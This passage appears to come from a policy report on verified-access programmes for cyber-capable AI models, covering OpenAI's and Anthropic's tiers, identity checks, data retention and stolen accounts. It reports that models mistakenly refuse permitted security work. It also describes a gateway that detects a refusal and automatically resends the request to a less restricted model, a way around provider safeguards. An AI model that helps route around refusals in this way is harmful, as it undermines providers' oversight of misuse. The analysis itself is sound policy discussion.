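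Switching to a self-hosted model keeps data in-house. Hugging Face points out that none of the attacker's data, or the stolen credentials in it, left its systems. Using a provider's hosted model may mean letting the provider store a client's secrets. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic began keeping business customers' data from its strongest models for 30 days as a safety measure. Such retention helps a provider catch offenders, but it alone could be a reason for a tester bound by a confidentiality agreement to leave.

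When a security professional stops using a provider's model, the provider can no longer see their work and loses examples of mistaken refusals that it could use to make its filters more accurate.

Talos recommends several ways to reduce dependence on one provider, including a gateway that detects a refusal and automatically sends the same request to a less restricted model. A team with such a gateway switches models after every refusal, with almost no delay. The original provider still sees the refused request, but not the other model's answer or what the team did with it. Running both systems takes work, and Talos notes that teams wanting their own hardware may wait months for graphics processors. Responders still have a strong reason to prepare, as SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also advises, because otherwise they may have to choose a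 model during a break-in.

### Verified access in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer verified access in tiers. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development |
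| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

In November 2026, an individual who wanted Daybreak Blue had to go through these steps, as OpenAI sets them out:

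1. Be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan.
2. Register two secure ways of signing in, including a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Passwords and codes sent by text message then stop working.
3. Verify their identity.
4. Choose which physical key to use for Daybreak.
5. Wait for OpenAI's decision, which also takes account of the intended use and the risk. Completing the checks does not guarantee approval.
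6. Turn reduced refusals on when they need them, since approval alone leaves the normal safeguards in place.

Approval does not reduce refusals equally on every model. On GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, only Red users get fewer refusals, while Blue users face the same standard safeguards as the public. If Astra refuses a verified malware analyst with Blue access, the analyst has to use a weaker OpenAI model, such as GPT-6 Sol, or look elsewhere. OpenAI says it is working to extend the exception to Blue users.

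Blue access removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but not the model's trained refusals, so completion of OpenAI's advanced requests rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%. To reach 95.0%, OpenAI had to train a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it offers to Red users. Red users need separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. Neither tier permits testing a system without its owner's authorisation, and customers may not resell their access.

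### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic divides access by releasing the same model under two names. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that this began in June with Fable 5, for the general public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. When a Fable user asked about hacking, Anthropic sent the request to Opus 4.8, an older model, and told the user. This let the public use the new model's full ability for most purposes but not for hacking. Anthropic kept the arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September.

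By December, all three tiers of Anthropic's programme included Mythos 5.1 and the newer Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that varied by tier. Individuals applying for Defense Access had to show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and might also be asked to take a selfie. They also had to confirm that their account used multi-factor authentication and that they replaced API keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aimed to answer within two days.

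Red Team Access required much more. A company had to confirm that it ran background checks, controlled its employees' devices and limited outgoing network connections. A testing firm also needed evidence of its work, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without these could show that it had been registered for at least a year, employed two certified testers and had done a recent job for a client. Anthropic aimed to decide within two weeks but warned that high demand was causing delays.

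Approval covered only a company's own systems. To test a client's systems, the firm needed further approval for each service, which took about another week. Even if Anthropic met both targets, a new customer would wait about three weeks before starting paid work with the model. Every tier prohibited extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, and any request with stated malicious intent. Approved users could also expect the model to refuse some permitted work by mistake.

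### Independent researchers and small firms

The tiers cover much of what the student defenders needed, since Defense Access includes malware analysis and incident response. They offer much less to someone who works alone and writes exploits, although OpenAI has made exceptions for a few individuals. A one-person company might qualify with Anthropic if the company itself is credited with finding a catalogued flaw, but it would still have to meet security requirements designed for larger firms.

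People who use a model through another company's product have had an additional problem getting verified. In *Cyber blocks*, a discussion on the support forum of the programming tool Cursor, a developer of security apps complained in June that most requests to Opus 4.8 failed. Anthropic sent the developer to Cursor for verification, and Cursor replied that it would offer this to large business customers first. Another user got a similar answer in August, in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*. Anthropic now accepts applications through outside platforms, but each platform has to provide the application link.

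Anthropic can reasonably reply that it began with the organisations whose failures would harm the most people. It says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that early access gave defenders time to fix flaws before similar models reached attackers, and that it wants to reach as many defenders as it safely can. The programme has grown quickly. The security researcher Helton got approval within a few days in the spring, and individuals can now use Mythos for defensive work. But providers have little information about unknown researchers, and better forms won't fully solve that. A professional association or university could, for example, vouch for its members if providers were willing to accept its word.

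### False and stolen identities

Offenders can also apply for verified access, or steal an account that has already passed the checks. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai daybreak security ai*, at least a few unauthorised parties got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model within about a month of its announcement. The article does not explain how they got in, so it shows that restrictions can fail but not whether identity checks would have helped.

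The current requirements are well suited to countering the trade in stolen credentials. A thief in another country who has a password can't log in without the physical key, and an API key that expires after a week is worth less to a reseller. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic also stops accepting static or long-lived keys for Defense Access. The requirements do less against a dishonest employee of an approved firm, or against a front company, which can answer the security questions falsely because applicants attest to many of the controls themselves.

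Monitoring and the remaining refusals provide a second line of defence, but it may be weak in places. Helton was still not supposed to get help with ransomware after he was approved, but he thought the controls worked more like a suggestion than a firm barrier. That was one user's impression of an early version of the programme.

### Dependence on a provider's judgement

Even an honest, well-established company needs the provider's approval, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. In October, Anthropic listed several reasons it might reject an organisation, including the organisation's legal environment and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

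Mark Dowd, a well-known security researcher, objects to large private companies deciding alone what is acceptable in his field. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which suggests that connections may have helped. The US government also placed export restrictions on Mythos and Fable in June, so a foreign customer could have lost a tool for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

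Providers argue that someone has to decide who gets access while safeguards remain imprecise. Anthropic concedes in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, to its knowledge, nobody has built safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model with Mythos's abilities. This is a good reason to restrict access, but not to give the provider the final say. Published criteria, reasons for each rejection and an outside appeal would make security professionals less dependent on the provider without opening the model to everyone.

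Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, doubts that restricting access achieves much. He argues that smaller open models can equal frontier ones when run with better agent software, and that any American lead lasts only a few months. If he is right, access checks mainly burden honest users. His argument is strong for tasks that open models already do well, but it goes too far for the hardest ones. Kimi K3, his main example, did far worse than the best closed models on AISI's 32-step attack.

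### Do these schemes reduce switching?

No published data show that verified access keeps security professionals from turning to uncensored models. OpenAI said in April that it planned to expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and Axios reported in June that Anthropic had admitted more than 200 companies and governments. Neither figure shows what those users would otherwise have used. The rise in completed requests from 1.5% to 95.0% shows that the right access tier removes nearly all refusals of one kind. That removes one reason to switch to an uncensored model, but some users have other reasons.

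CNA reports that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the attack, which might have shown whether verified access keeps users from leaving. But neither company has said whether Hugging Face now uses OpenAI's models for incidents it would previously have analysed with GLM-5.2. Clement Delangue, one of Hugging Face's founders, responded to the episode by calling for powerful open models for all defenders, so he evidently did not think admission to the programme was enough. Thompson's complaint about inconsistent limits inside the relaxed programmes also suggests that verified users may still leave.

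Stagno's case shows that a scheme could have the opposite effect. Anthropic normally requires users in its programme to let it retain their data, which a researcher guarding an unpublished flaw may find less acceptable than a refusal. The company exempts some organisations and plans to let others store the data on cloud systems they control. If professionals run their own models mainly for confidentiality, the cloud option may keep more of them in the programme than a faster identity check would.

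A provider with a waiting list for verified access could test whether admitting applicants reduces their use of open models. It could randomly choose which of two equally qualified applicants to admit first, then ask both a month later which models they had used for refused work. The difference in open-model use between applicants admitted earlier and later would estimate how much switching the scheme prevents. An independent group would need to collect the answers, because applicants still waiting might not want to tell the provider that they had moved to a competitor.
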